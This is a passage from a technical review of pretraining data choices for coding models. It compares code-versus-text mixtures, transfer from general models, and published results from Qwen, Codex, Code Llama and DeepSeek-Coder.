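The three high-compute runs also showed how much data code models need. All three used the same amount of compute but divided it differently between model size and data. The lowest loss, 0.2538, came from a 2.27-billion-parameter model trained on 150 tokens per parameter. A larger model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual recommendation for ordinary text, reached 0.2568, and a smaller one trained on 424 tokens per parameter reached 0.2585. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) likewise found that the best balance between model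 size and data differs from skill to skill. A developer who needs 150 tokens of code per parameter may well run out of good code, which is the practical reason to ask whether ordinary text could make up the difference.

### Text as a free extra

Luo and colleagues compare the three sets of runs at equal numbers of code tokens. For example, they compare a model trained on 7 billion tokens of pure code with models trained on 7 billion tokens of code plus 3 billion of text, or about 16 billion in the text-heavy mixture. The models trained on mixtures therefore train on 43% or 233% more tokens in total.

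This arrangement favours mixtures of code and text because they get longer training. A mixture could do better for that reason alone, since there was no control group trained for the extra time on something else. If pure code still does better, the text must have done harm.

The table lists the main comparisons that Luo and colleagues draw from the fitted curves. "Ratio" means code tokens per parameter.

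| Slice through the fitted curves | Result | What the training runs cover |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million parameters | Both mixtures win at low ratios (below about 40); the 70% code mixture stays ahead until nearly 300 | Nothing: the smallest trained model has 201 million |
| 173 million parameters | The advantage of the mixtures has almost gone | Nothing, though 201 million is close |
| 0.94 billion parameters | Pure code wins at every ratio | Ratios from about 2 to 136, with models just above and below this size |
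| Ratio of 18.3 | The 70% code mixture wins below 100 million parameters | Only models of 201 million and up |
| Ratio of 336 | Pure code wins, then the 70% mixture, then the 30% mixture | Models up to about 380 million |

Every clear win for text in this table is outside the range of the trained models. The smallest trained model is more than six times the size of the 31.6-million-parameter model in the top row. At 31.6 million parameters, a ratio below 40 also means less than 1.3 billion tokens of code, and the smallest pure-code runs used 2 billion. Luo and colleagues left out models below 0.2 billion parameters because they contribute little to the fit. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict larger models, but it makes the fit a poor guide at 31.6 million. The fitted surfaces may still cross somewhere in the bottom corner of the grid. But the advantage of text has nearly disappeared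 at 173 million parameters, so any benefit within the trained range is probably small and could easily be smaller than the fitting error.

The result at 0.94 billion parameters doesn't have this problem, because that size lies between two trained sizes, 0.798 and 1.13 billion, and the runs cover a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. The result is also surprisingly strong. At the low end of that range, the model had only about two tokens of code per parameter, and adding text to that code still made it worse at predicting code.

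Tuning could explain part of this. Luo and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size for each run by a rule that its developers had checked on a code recipe. If the rule suits pure code better than mixtures, it put the mixtures at a disadvantage. Both mixtures also contained a lot of text, and a corpus with 5% text might behave differently from one with 30%.

The fitted curves also show off-task knowledge hurting small networks least, although they should suffer most if the harm came from it taking up space. Luo and colleagues suggest that text acts as a regularizer in small models (it stops them from fitting a small amount of code too closely) and supplies some transferable knowledge, while larger models learn well enough from code alone and are worse off for the unrelated material. They didn't test this explanation, and the small-model half of the pattern is an extrapolation, so the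 pattern may be weaker than the curves suggest.

### The same budget spent on more code

On a fixed compute budget, adding text also means training on less code, and the standard formula gives a rough idea of how much that matters. For a model with 200 million parameters and 4 billion tokens of code, it predicts a loss of 0.373. The 70% mixture would add 1.7 billion tokens of text. Adding 1.7 billion tokens of new code instead would lower the predicted loss to 0.363, so the text would have to lower the loss by 2.8% to match that. In the text-heavy mixture, it would have to lower the loss by about 8%.

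So a developer who has enough code and cares only about predicting code should probably leave the text out, even for the smallest models in the grid. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) also supports this. Its fitted law predicts that training on one domain alone is typically the best way to lower the loss on that domain, at least when the domains overlap little.

That agreement is partly a result of the measure used. Loss on one kind of text tends to be lowest for models trained on that kind of text, as long as there is plenty of it. Production code contains some English, in comments and function names, but no requests from people. A model could get much better at understanding requests while its average loss on a private codebase hardly changed.

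### Qwen's trial mixtures

Developers of coding models often include ordinary text in the training data. A well-known justification comes from *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of coding models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hui, Yang and colleagues compared models trained on three mixtures of code, text and mathematics, using benchmarks. They report that the mixture with 70% code outperformed the others, even those with more code, and suggest that text and mathematics may help with coding once there is enough of them.

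On coding, their own scores don't bear this out (the column headings give the proportions of code, text and mathematics):

| Benchmark | 100 : 0 : 0 | 85 : 10 : 5 | 70 : 20 : 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common coding tests | 49.8 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 40.3 | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| MATH | 10.3 | 26.1 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K | 23.8 | 52.5 | 64.5 |
| MMLU | 42.8 | 56.8 | 62.9 |
| C-Eval | 35.9 | 57.1 | 64.0 |
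| HellaSwag | 58.3 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Average | 37.3 | 48.9 | 55.0 |

(The report prints 31.3 as the average for pure code, but the seven scores average 37.3. It also gives the middle mixture's share of text as 15% in one place, which would make the total 105%.)

Pure code has the highest score in both coding rows. The 70% mixture wins by a wide margin on mathematics and general knowledge, which raises its average. It also beats the 85% mixture at coding, so the remark about groups with more code is true at coding for one of the two groups. Hui and colleagues used the proportions 70 : 20 : 10 for the final dataset of 5.2 trillion tokens, a sensible choice for a model that should also do mathematics and answer questions. A developer who cared even more about language would use much less code, since *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) puts the best share of code for reasoning in ordinary language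 at only 15–25%.

The Qwen trials and the runs by Luo and colleagues mostly agree on coding, and the Qwen trials add an estimate of the difference in benchmark scores. Hui and colleagues don't give the length of the trial runs. If all three were equally long, the model trained on the 70% mixture got 30% less code than the pure-code model and scored only 1.5 to 2 points lower. In that case, either the text and mathematics made up for most of the missing code, or the last 30% of the code added little.

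Differences of this size could also be noise. The model trained on 85% code scored at least 5 points lower on the common coding tests than the models with the next higher and next lower shares of code. Having less code can't explain that drop, because the model trained on 70% code had even less and scored higher. An unlucky training run seems at least as likely as the threshold that Hui and colleagues propose, which would mean that a little text harms coding and more text repairs the harm.

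The pure-code model had probably also learned from ordinary text. It scored 42.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to medicine, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained only on program files would be unlikely to do so well. The trial models may have started from Qwen's general model, as the final ones apparently did, or the "code" may have included the tutorials, blogs and documentation that Hui and colleagues collected along with source files. In either case, the trials show what happens when a developer leaves ordinary text out of one stage of training, which is a much milder form of narrowing than leaving it out entirely.

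"Pure code" is a loose term in the other experiment as well. Luo and colleagues' corpus includes notebooks and web pages, and a third of it is categorized as "Others". Neither experiment shows what a model trained without any English would be like.

### The English in the prompt

Each HumanEval problem gives the first lines of a Python function and a short English description of what it should do. Training on text might therefore help with benchmarks even when it doesn't lower the loss on code. When Jha pruned a model at random, it got better by one of these measures and worse by the other, and the same can happen in pretraining. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models trained on 95 billion tokens of Python and 30 billion of web text, with different shares of the network idle at any moment. Past a certain point, increasing the idle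 share still lowered the pretraining loss but made the models worse at HumanEval and MBPP.

Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, found a similar conflict when choosing data. Rubin trained small models on a corpus that was always 70% ordinary Python and varied the remaining 30%. Some of that 30% came from OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming instructions with answers in code, and some from short synthetic exercises in skills such as searching, planning and tracking what a program does. After identical fine-tuning, Rubin counted the share of HumanEval problems that each model solved at least once in 20 attempts:

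| The variable 30% of the corpus | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| More ordinary Python | 16.5 |
| Synthetic exercises only | 15.9 |
| Half instructions, half exercises | 20.7 |
| Three quarters instructions, one quarter exercises | 22.6 |
| Instructions only | 19.5 |

Replacing some of the ordinary Python with instructions and answers helped the models. Rubin then let an automatic scheduler choose the proportions by estimating which data would reduce the training loss fastest. Within 5,000 steps, the scheduler had cut the instructions to less than 5% of the variable part of the data. The resulting models scored 2.4 to 11 points lower than matching models with fixed proportions.

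This is good evidence that a developer shouldn't choose a mixture by loss alone, but weaker evidence that English itself helps. OpenCodeInstruct contains a lot of code, and Rubin fine-tuned every model on it, so the models pretrained on it had already trained on the format. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the gap between 19.5 and 22.6 is only about five problems.

*State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), from the Indian company Infosys, describes an experiment that varied ordinary text and mathematics more directly. The developers of Mify-Coder, a coding model with 2.5 billion parameters, started from a model trained on business text, trained it on 50 billion tokens of pure code, and then tried three mixtures of code, text and mathematics. The number of HumanEval problems solved hardly changed, from 30 with 92.7% code to 29 with 78% and 28 with 75.8%. Scores on CruxEval-O,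 which asks what a given Python function will output, changed more, from 12.4% to 17.5% and then 14.9%. The developers chose the 78% mixture. However, the last two mixtures differ by only about two percentage points of code, and the CruxEval-O score still fell by 2.6 points between them, so some of the earlier gain of 5.1 points may be chance. Because text and mathematics rose together, the experiment also can't show which of them helped.

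None of these pretraining experiments tested whether the model follows instructions, the ability that a lack of ordinary text seems most likely to damage. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of 14 pretrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 120,000 examples of code, of ordinary language, or of both in equal parts. Either the code version or the mixed version did best on every test of writing code, on 86% of the tests of mathematics and code understanding, and on 64% of the language tests, which include IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer.

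The figure of 64% is less impressive because luck alone would give about 50%. Each model had four versions, counting the one without any fine-tuning, and the figure covers two of them. Every model had also learned English in pretraining, and the "code" examples were themselves requests with code as the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model that already knows English doesn't need many ordinary-language examples in fine-tuning to become a better programmer, but not how well a model would follow instructions if it had learned from code alone.

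### Which text, and how clean

The kind of text seems to matter more than the amount. When Hui and colleagues passed web pages about programming through four rounds of filtering, the average score on HumanEval and MBPP rose from 41.6% to 46.8%, a larger difference than the one between pure code and the 70% mixture. The Qwen team got a larger effect by rewriting such pages. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using an earlier Qwen coding model to remove advertisements and stray formatting and produce clean documents. Training on the rewritten pages raised the score on EvalPlus, a set of Python problems with stricter tests, from 54.4% to 63.1%, and on MultiPL-E, which covers several programming languages, from 36.0% to 48.4%. Some of this gain may come from distillation, since the rewriting model was good at programming and could have improved the content as well as the layout.

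These pages are on-task text because they explain code, so a developer who wanted to remove history and medicine could keep them all. The gains from cleaning them don't support keeping the rest of the web. But those gains may help explain why experiments with text disagree, since the effect of making text 30% of a corpus could depend on whether that text is tidy programming tutorials or random web pages.

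Mathematics is a more interesting case because it is neither code nor general knowledge. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the mathematics from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and replaced it with more of the other data, including code. The average score on ten programming tests fell by about 1 point in a model with 5 billion parameters and by about 3 points in one with 1 billion. Two tests account for the whole drop in the smaller model.

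The results on individual tests are hard to interpret. In their main model, Zhao and colleagues found that including mathematics in the training data raised scores on contest problems (by 37% on CodeForces and 11% on LiveCodeBench, in relative terms) and lowered the score on CruxEval by 17%. They report the same pattern in four other models, but their detailed scores show the models with mathematics doing better on CruxEval in all four and worse on LiveCodeBench in three. Mathematics seems to help programming a little on average, so a developer who replaces all of it with other text and code would probably lose a little performance. The evidence that ordinary text helps is weaker.

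### How the best share of text changes with scale

If the fitted curves are right, the best share of text shrinks as models grow. Among the three mixtures that Luo and colleagues tried, a very small model trained on little code does best with 30% text, and a model with a billion parameters does best with none. So a developer can't safely choose the mixture for a large model by testing tiny ones, a common way to save money.

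*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) makes the opposite case. It reports the best mixture for a model with 70 million parameters and for one with 280 million that trained for five times as many steps. The two mixtures had a cosine similarity of 91%, which the paper cites as support for using small models as stand-ins for larger ones. But noticeably different mixtures can have a high cosine similarity, because proportions are never negative. For example, a mixture of 70% code and 30% text has a similarity of 93% to an even split. The paper's mixtures were also meant to suit general tasks, for which models of any size would probably need some of every kind of data.

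The supply of code matters as well as the size of the model. Luo and colleagues had much more code than any of their pure-code runs needed. At 150 tokens per parameter, their whole pool of 896 billion tokens could train a model with about 6 billion parameters without repeating code, and their law predicts that the best ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising with the compute budget. The developer of a larger model has to repeat code, find more of it or add other data.

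*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) calculates what share of the training mixture should come from a scarce kind of data. Suppose a developer plans to train on 100 billion tokens but has only 20 billion tokens of code. With pure code, the model would train on each file five times. With 60% code, it would train on each file three times, and the other 40 billion tokens would be other text. The paper fits a scaling law that predicts loss on the scarce material from the total amount of training, the amount of scarce material and its share of the mixture, then solves for the share with the lowest predicted loss. It measures the effect of choosing a wrong share as the fraction of training tokens wasted, which is similar to the compute ratio.

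Their experiments used different languages and kinds of prose, which have more in common with each other than Python has with a novel, so the best share for code could be quite different. The added material's similarity to the target seems to matter a good deal. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025), which is separate from the paper by Luo and colleagues, compared training on 64 billion tokens of one programming language twice with training on them once and adding 64 billion tokens of another language, for a total of 128 billion either way. For most languages with little code available, adding the other language gave a significantly lower loss than repetition.

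Both models in that comparison train for equally long, a control that Luo and colleagues' experiment lacks. None of these studies ran the equivalent test with English, which would train one model on repeated passes through a limited supply of code and another on the same code plus ordinary text, at a size where the code runs out. Luo and colleagues' result at 0.94 billion parameters suggests that text would be a poor substitute, because there it was worse than no extra training. But their models saw each piece of code only once, and text might compare better with a fifth pass through the same files.

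## Starting a specialist from a general model or from nothing

The experiments on data mixtures put ordinary text and code into the same training run. But general models already exist, so developers more often choose between training one of them further on code and training a new model from random weights on little besides code. Only the new model will never have had the off-task knowledge. How much a developer loses by starting from random weights depends mostly on how much data there is for the target task, and there is a great deal of code.

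### How much Python a general model is worth

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the advantage of starting from a general model. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python from GitHub. Some models started from random weights, and others had first been trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia. They also varied the amount of Python, up to about 22 billion characters, and trained each model until its loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

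They express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of Python, which they call the effective data transferred. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python. A model of the same size that starts from random weights will need more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount is the effective data transferred, $D_T$. Where Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

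$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,p^{\beta}$$

$p$ is the number of parameters. For pretraining on ordinary text, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. "Scarce" means at most a tenth of the Python a model of that size would need to get within 1% of its best possible loss.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel:

$$D_T \approx 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million}$$

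The text pretraining was worth 142 million characters of Python, or about 475 times as much as the model actually had. (Hernandez and colleagues plot this same case and read off a factor of about 1,000, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two for a single model.)

The small exponent on $D_F$ makes the benefit shrink in relative terms. Ten times as much Python raises $D_T$ by only half, so the ratio of transferred to real data falls by a factor of 6.6. For the same model:

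| Python available (characters) | Effective data transferred | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| 3 million | 216 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 326 million | 11 |

A plausible reason is that most of what a model learns from English that helps it with Python can also be learned from Python. Python comments and function names contain English, and keeping track of what came earlier helps a model predict both kinds of text. A model trained on very little Python benefits from having learned these things from English, but with enough Python it would have learned them anyway.

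Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. In the example above, the fitted formula for this mix gives a ratio of about 1,800 instead of 475. Replacing half of the English with code in languages such as Java and C therefore increased the value of pretraining less than fourfold, a surprisingly small gain for material so much closer to the target. The researchers take this as an argument for training entirely on the target task where possible.

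Web text contains some stray code, which could explain part of the benefit. Before any fine-tuning, the larger pretrained models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text corpus. Hernandez and colleagues added that much real Python to the corpus. They reasoned that if stray Python explained the whole effect, this equivalent amount of Python should double. It grew 4.5-fold, so they attribute most of the benefit to the text rather than the stray code.

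The test isn't quite decisive, though. Each added character of Python was worth about 3.5 characters, presumably because a model that knows English learns more from it. At that rate, less than 0.1% of stray Python could account for the original effect. Training on text written before programming was invented would avoid the problem, and researchers have since trained a model on text up to 1930 and then taught it to program.

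### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining can also make a model worse at the target task. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better starting from random weights than from pretrained ones. The pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size should need. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that the weights settle into a configuration that suits English and further training can't fully undo it.

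The researchers used training settings that others had tuned for learning English from scratch, so better settings might have avoided the problem. They also say that large models might behave differently. Still, in the fitted curves from the mixture experiments, the benefit of ordinary text similarly disappeared as code became plentiful.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that puts a limit on what off-task pretraining can do:

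$$L = \left(A\,q^{-a} + G\right) f^{-b} + E$$

Here $q$ is the amount of pretraining data, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ is the loss that remains however much data there is. As the pretraining data grows, the term $A\,q^{-a}$ shrinks towards zero and leaves $G$, the transfer gap. A developer short of target-task data can make up for it with more general pretraining if $G$ is small, but if $G$ is large, general pretraining soon stops helping and the developer needs more target-task data.

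### Codex found no lasting benefit

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. They had 159 gigabytes of Python to train on. They expected that starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's general model, would help, because their test problems were in English. To their surprise, it brought no improvement over starting from nothing, which the researchers suggest was because they had so much Python. Models that started from GPT-3 learned faster, though, so they used that starting point for the rest of their experiments.

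The formula for transferred data supports this explanation. For the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, it gives about 13 billion characters, or 8% of the Python that Chen and colleagues already had. An increase of 8% in the data would hardly show up in the results. (This stretches the formula to a larger model than any in the original fit.)

Chen and colleagues don't give scores for the two starting points, so starting from GPT-3 may have had a small benefit. The lack of a large one is still informative, because GPT-3 had already learned English, and the problems in HumanEval, the test that Chen and colleagues introduced, are described in English. The Python files apparently contained enough English for a model to learn to read those descriptions.

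### Code Llama reached the same loss with half the tokens

In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They built their coding models by training Llama 2, Meta's general model, on 500 billion more tokens, 85% of them code. They also trained an identical 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same tokens. Code Llama reached the from-scratch model's final loss about halfway through training, with 240 billion fewer tokens.

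At Code Llama's scale, the transfer formula would predict a benefit of less than 2% of the code in the dataset. Several things could explain why the saving was so much larger:

- Llama 2 had already trained on 80 billion tokens of code. The 240 billion tokens saved would have included about 204 billion tokens of code, so this earlier code could account for a good part of the saving.
- The comparison used training loss on the whole mixture, and 15% of that was ordinary language or text about code. Llama 2 had a huge advantage on this part. Language is also harder to predict than code, as *Scaling Laws for Code* confirms. If a language token had four times the loss of a code token, the language would make up 41% of the average.
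- Hernandez and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving. Code Llama was still improving after 500 billion tokens, so some of its advantage may be the faster learning that Chen and colleagues also saw.

Rozière and colleagues add that the gap grew during training. This seems to count against the last explanation, but it may not if they measured the gap in tokens, because loss curves flatten over time and the gap in tokens could grow even while the difference in loss shrank. However, the comparison may understate the head start. Training runs usually end with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, which lowers the loss, and Code Llama hadn't had most of that reduction by the halfway point. A run planned to stop there would have ended with a lower loss.

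Starting from a general model saves training only for a developer who doesn't have to train the general model first. Code Llama started from Llama 2, which had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. Including those, it needed about 2.26 trillion tokens to match a model trained on 0.5 trillion. A developer who wanted only a coding model and had to do all the training would have done much better to start from scratch.

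Rozière and colleagues didn't report benchmark scores for the model trained from scratch, so their comparison doesn't show whether it wrote worse programs.

### DeepSeek-Coder, scored skill by skill

The benchmark scores that Code Llama's comparison lacks are available for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Of these, 87% were code, 10% were English text about programming and 3% were Chinese articles on other subjects. They then made a second version, v1.5, by starting from DeepSeek's general 7-billion-parameter model and training it on 2 trillion further tokens, 70% of them code. (Their conclusion says 2 billion, almost certainly a slip, since so short a run could hardly have taught a general model to program this well.)

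The table compares the two after fine-tuning on instructions. Scores are percentages.

| Skill | Test | From scratch | From a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | HumanEval, in eight languages | 66.1 | 64.1 |
| Code | MBPP | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Mathematics | MATH, solved by writing programs | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Language and knowledge | MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 37.2 | 49.5 |
| Language and knowledge | BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 46.9 | 53.3 |
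| Language and knowledge | HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.0 | 72.2 |
| Language and knowledge | WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| Language and knowledge | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 37.4 | 48.1 |

Starting from a general model helped with everything except programming, where the model trained from scratch was slightly ahead. Before instruction fine-tuning, the two were nearly equal on MBPP, at 60.6% and 60.4%. The models solved the mathematics problems by writing code, so if their programming was equally good, the gain in mathematics must have come from understanding the problem or knowing the mathematics.

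The two versions differ in more than their starting point, which complicates the comparison. The second version saw about 1.4 trillion tokens of code in its last stage of training, plus whatever code the general model had learned from, while the first saw 1.74 trillion. Some of the second version's extra training text was about mathematics, which could explain its better MATH score without any help from general knowledge. The first version, trained from scratch, was also trained to fill gaps in the middle of files, which these tests don't measure. Rozière and colleagues found that such training lowered their own 7-billion-parameter model's scores on ordinary coding tests by about 0.6 points. None of these differences is large enough to hide a big programming benefit from starting with a general model, but together they could hide a small one.

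Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best coding models are built on strong general ones, because a coding assistant has to understand instructions in ordinary language. Their programming scores don't support this. The argument could still be right about real work, where requests are longer and vaguer than HumanEval problems, but these tests can't show whether it is.

### Following instructions without a general education

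The first DeepSeek-Coder is probably the closest example here of a narrow model at a realistic scale. It learned to follow programming requests well. After fine-tuning on 2 billion tokens of instructions, it solved 78.6% of the Python problems in HumanEval, compared with 76.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the general model behind an early version of ChatGPT. It scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo on MBPP (65.4% against 70.8%) and on recent LeetCode contest problems (19.4% against 23.3%).

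So a model can learn to understand programming requests from English about programming. The model in this case had 200 billion tokens of such English (10% of 2 trillion), mostly from documentation and question-and-answer pages. Removing that English along with the history and medicine would be a very different experiment.

There is a hint that narrowing a model further can make it worse at understanding problem descriptions. Rozière and colleagues trained Code Llama on another 100 billion tokens, three quarters of them Python, and tested it on APPS, a set of programming problems with longer and less direct descriptions. They report that the extra training slightly lowered scores on the easier problems and raised them on competition problems. They suggest that in the easier problems, understanding the description is often harder than writing the solution.

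Their detailed scores show this only for the largest of the three models they tested. With five attempts at each problem, the 34-billion-parameter model fell from 32.8% to 28.9% on introductory problems and from 8.8% to 7.8% on interview problems, but rose from 2.9% to 3.5% on competition problems. The two smaller models improved at every level. If losing ordinary language harmed a model's reading, the smallest model should have suffered at least as much, so the drop may have another cause. Whatever the cause, a coding model can improve on HumanEval, as the 34-billion-parameter model did (from 48.8% to 53.7%), and still get worse at problems with harder descriptions.

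### Both routes survived

Developers haven't settled on one starting point. *Scaling Laws for Code* lists coding models of both kinds. Two of its examples from 2025, OpenCoder and ByteDance's Seed-Coder, started from scratch. DeepSeek switched to a general model as the starting point for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and Qwen2.5-Coder and Google's CodeGemma also started from general models. Mify-Coder, another 2025 model, started from a model trained on business text. By 2026, developers could also cut a coding specialist out of a general mixture-of-experts model, as Jha did.

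Developers build programming models both from general models and from scratch, which suggests that the starting point makes only a small difference to programming ability. If a general start gave a large advantage, they would probably have stopped training from scratch. This is weak evidence, though, because developers have other reasons for their choice. A company that already owns a good general model saves money by reusing it, and customers may want a programming assistant that can also explain a tax rule.

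### Medicine, finance and a tight size budget

Other subjects have specialists of both kinds. PubMedBERT's developers trained it from scratch on biomedical text. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT on a corpus that was about half financial and half general. BloombergGPT is therefore a broad model with an emphasis on finance, and comparing it with a later general model can't show what the general half of its corpus contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model without the general half.

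The transfer results suggest that starting from nothing makes sense only for a subject with a large body of text. In *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024), Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues tested smaller amounts. They trained models with 126 million parameters, small enough to run with little compute, for nine kinds of text, including medical abstracts, legal documents and parliamentary proceedings. For each kind, they had 1, 8 or 64 million tokens of specialist text (a million tokens is about ten books). Their general corpus was C4, the cleaned web text.

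The table gives the average perplexity over all nine kinds of text. Lower is better.

| Starting point | Parameters | 1 million tokens | 8 million | 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 126 million | 227.1 | 45.6 | 17.6 |
| General pretraining | 126 million | 18.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 |
| General pretraining | 771 million | 14.4 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

With so little specialist text, a model trained from nothing did far worse than a pretrained one. A rough interpolation between the figures in the first row suggests that the model without pretraining would have needed about 60 million tokens to match a pretrained model that had 1 million. In the terms Hernandez and colleagues use, general pretraining was equivalent to some 59 million extra tokens of specialist text. With 64 million tokens, the advantage of pretraining was much smaller but still considerable.

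These are averages, so the result for medicine alone could differ, but probably not by much when a model has only ten books of text to learn from.

Grangier and colleagues then found a better method than either of these. They sorted the general corpus into 1,024 clusters of similar documents and checked how often each cluster's kind of document appeared in the specialist text. Every document in cluster $c$ got the weight

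$$w(c) = \frac{\text{share of the specialist text in } c}{\text{share of the general corpus in } c}$$

If 5% of a set of medical abstracts falls into a cluster that holds 0.1% of the web corpus, pretraining samples documents from that cluster 50 times as often as it otherwise would. Clusters with nothing similar in the specialist text drop out. After this pretraining, the model trains on the specialist text as before.

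This method produced the best results among the small models. With 1 million tokens of specialist text, its model also beat the general model that was six times larger. The method took about 130 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with up to 530 for pretraining the small general model and 650 for the large one.

This result is some of the strongest evidence that off-task knowledge takes up capacity in a small network. Of two models the same size, the one trained on a narrower selection of the web predicted the target text better with a quarter of the computation. The useful part of general pretraining seems to have been the part that resembled the target. But Grangier and colleagues measured only perplexity and tried only one size of small model.

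The method is less attractive for a developer who needs many specialists, because each one requires its own pretraining run. Fifty of them would take about 6,500 hours, while fifty fine-tuned copies of one general model would share a single run. For this case, Grangier and colleagues trained a network with 1.4 billion parameters that could generate 32 small networks, each for a different part of the web. A developer picks the one closest to their task and fine-tunes it in about a minute. These models performed worse than models with their own pretraining run, but better than ordinary small models.

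Grangier and colleagues found that distillation brought little benefit once they counted the compute used to train the larger teacher model. Michaud and colleagues also got disappointing results from distillation.

### Large generalists and small specialists

Comparisons between finished products can seem to settle the question of narrowing, but they point in both directions. Some results on HumanEval favour the specialist:

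- Code Llama with 7 billion parameters solved 33.5%, against 30.5% for the general Llama 2 with 70 billion.
- A Codex model with 300 million parameters roughly matched GPT-J, a general model with 6 billion parameters that had trained on a corpus with 8% code.
- StarCoderBase, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 30.4%, against 26.2% for Google's general PaLM with 540 billion. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, describe how they trained it on 1 trillion tokens, mostly code.

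Other comparisons favour the general model. GPT-4 solved 84.1% of the Python problems, against 79.3% for the largest DeepSeek-Coder, which has 33 billion parameters. In mid-2024, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) described general models as reaching the best results in coding without special training on large code corpora.

None of these pairs isolates the effect of off-task knowledge. The specialists that beat larger general models had mostly trained on far more code. Llama 2 trained on 80 billion tokens of code, and Code Llama trained on more than 400 billion in addition to those. In the pairs where a large general model wins, it may have trained on more code than the specialist. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 10% of them code, has trained on 2 trillion tokens of code, as much as DeepSeek-Coder's entire corpus. It would also have many more parameters to store what it learned. If it then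 wins at programming, we can't tell how much, if anything, its knowledge of unrelated subjects such as Roman history contributed.

Size and data can outweigh the starting point. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder, which has 1.3 billion parameters and started from scratch, solved 34.8% of the Python problems in HumanEval. This was slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which started from a general model, probably because DeepSeek trained its model on more than three times as many tokens of code.

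In late 2026, general models lead in programming. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 10, and according to IT之家's *全球最强AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at programming. It also improved in scientific research, cybersecurity and robotics, so it is not a coding specialist. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, came first in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a test on the private code of real companies, resolving 38.8% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra came second. The test has only ten tasks, so the exact order means little, but both models are general.

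Even among the strongest general models, being better overall doesn't guarantee being better at programming. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of a general index of capabilities kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

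A fair test would need a coding specialist with the same size and training budget as Fable 5.2. Such a model might do better or worse than Fable, but a company has little reason to build one, because after spending that much on training it would want to sell the model to lawyers and biologists too.

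## Taking code out of a general model's training

If a general assistant's target task is reasoning in ordinary language, code can be treated as off-task material. A developer might leave code out so that the model can't write malware. But many developers believe that code teaches models to reason, even about subjects unrelated to programming, and have been adding more of it. Meta raised code's share of the training data from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3. The experiments suggest that leaving code out does little harm to a general model's everyday reasoning. The useful part of code seems to be its explicit structure, which other data can also have.

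### A gain of 8%, or of 4 points

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. Their text corpus contained web pages, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia, but nothing from GitHub or the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in ordinary language, two sets of factual questions and two coding tests.

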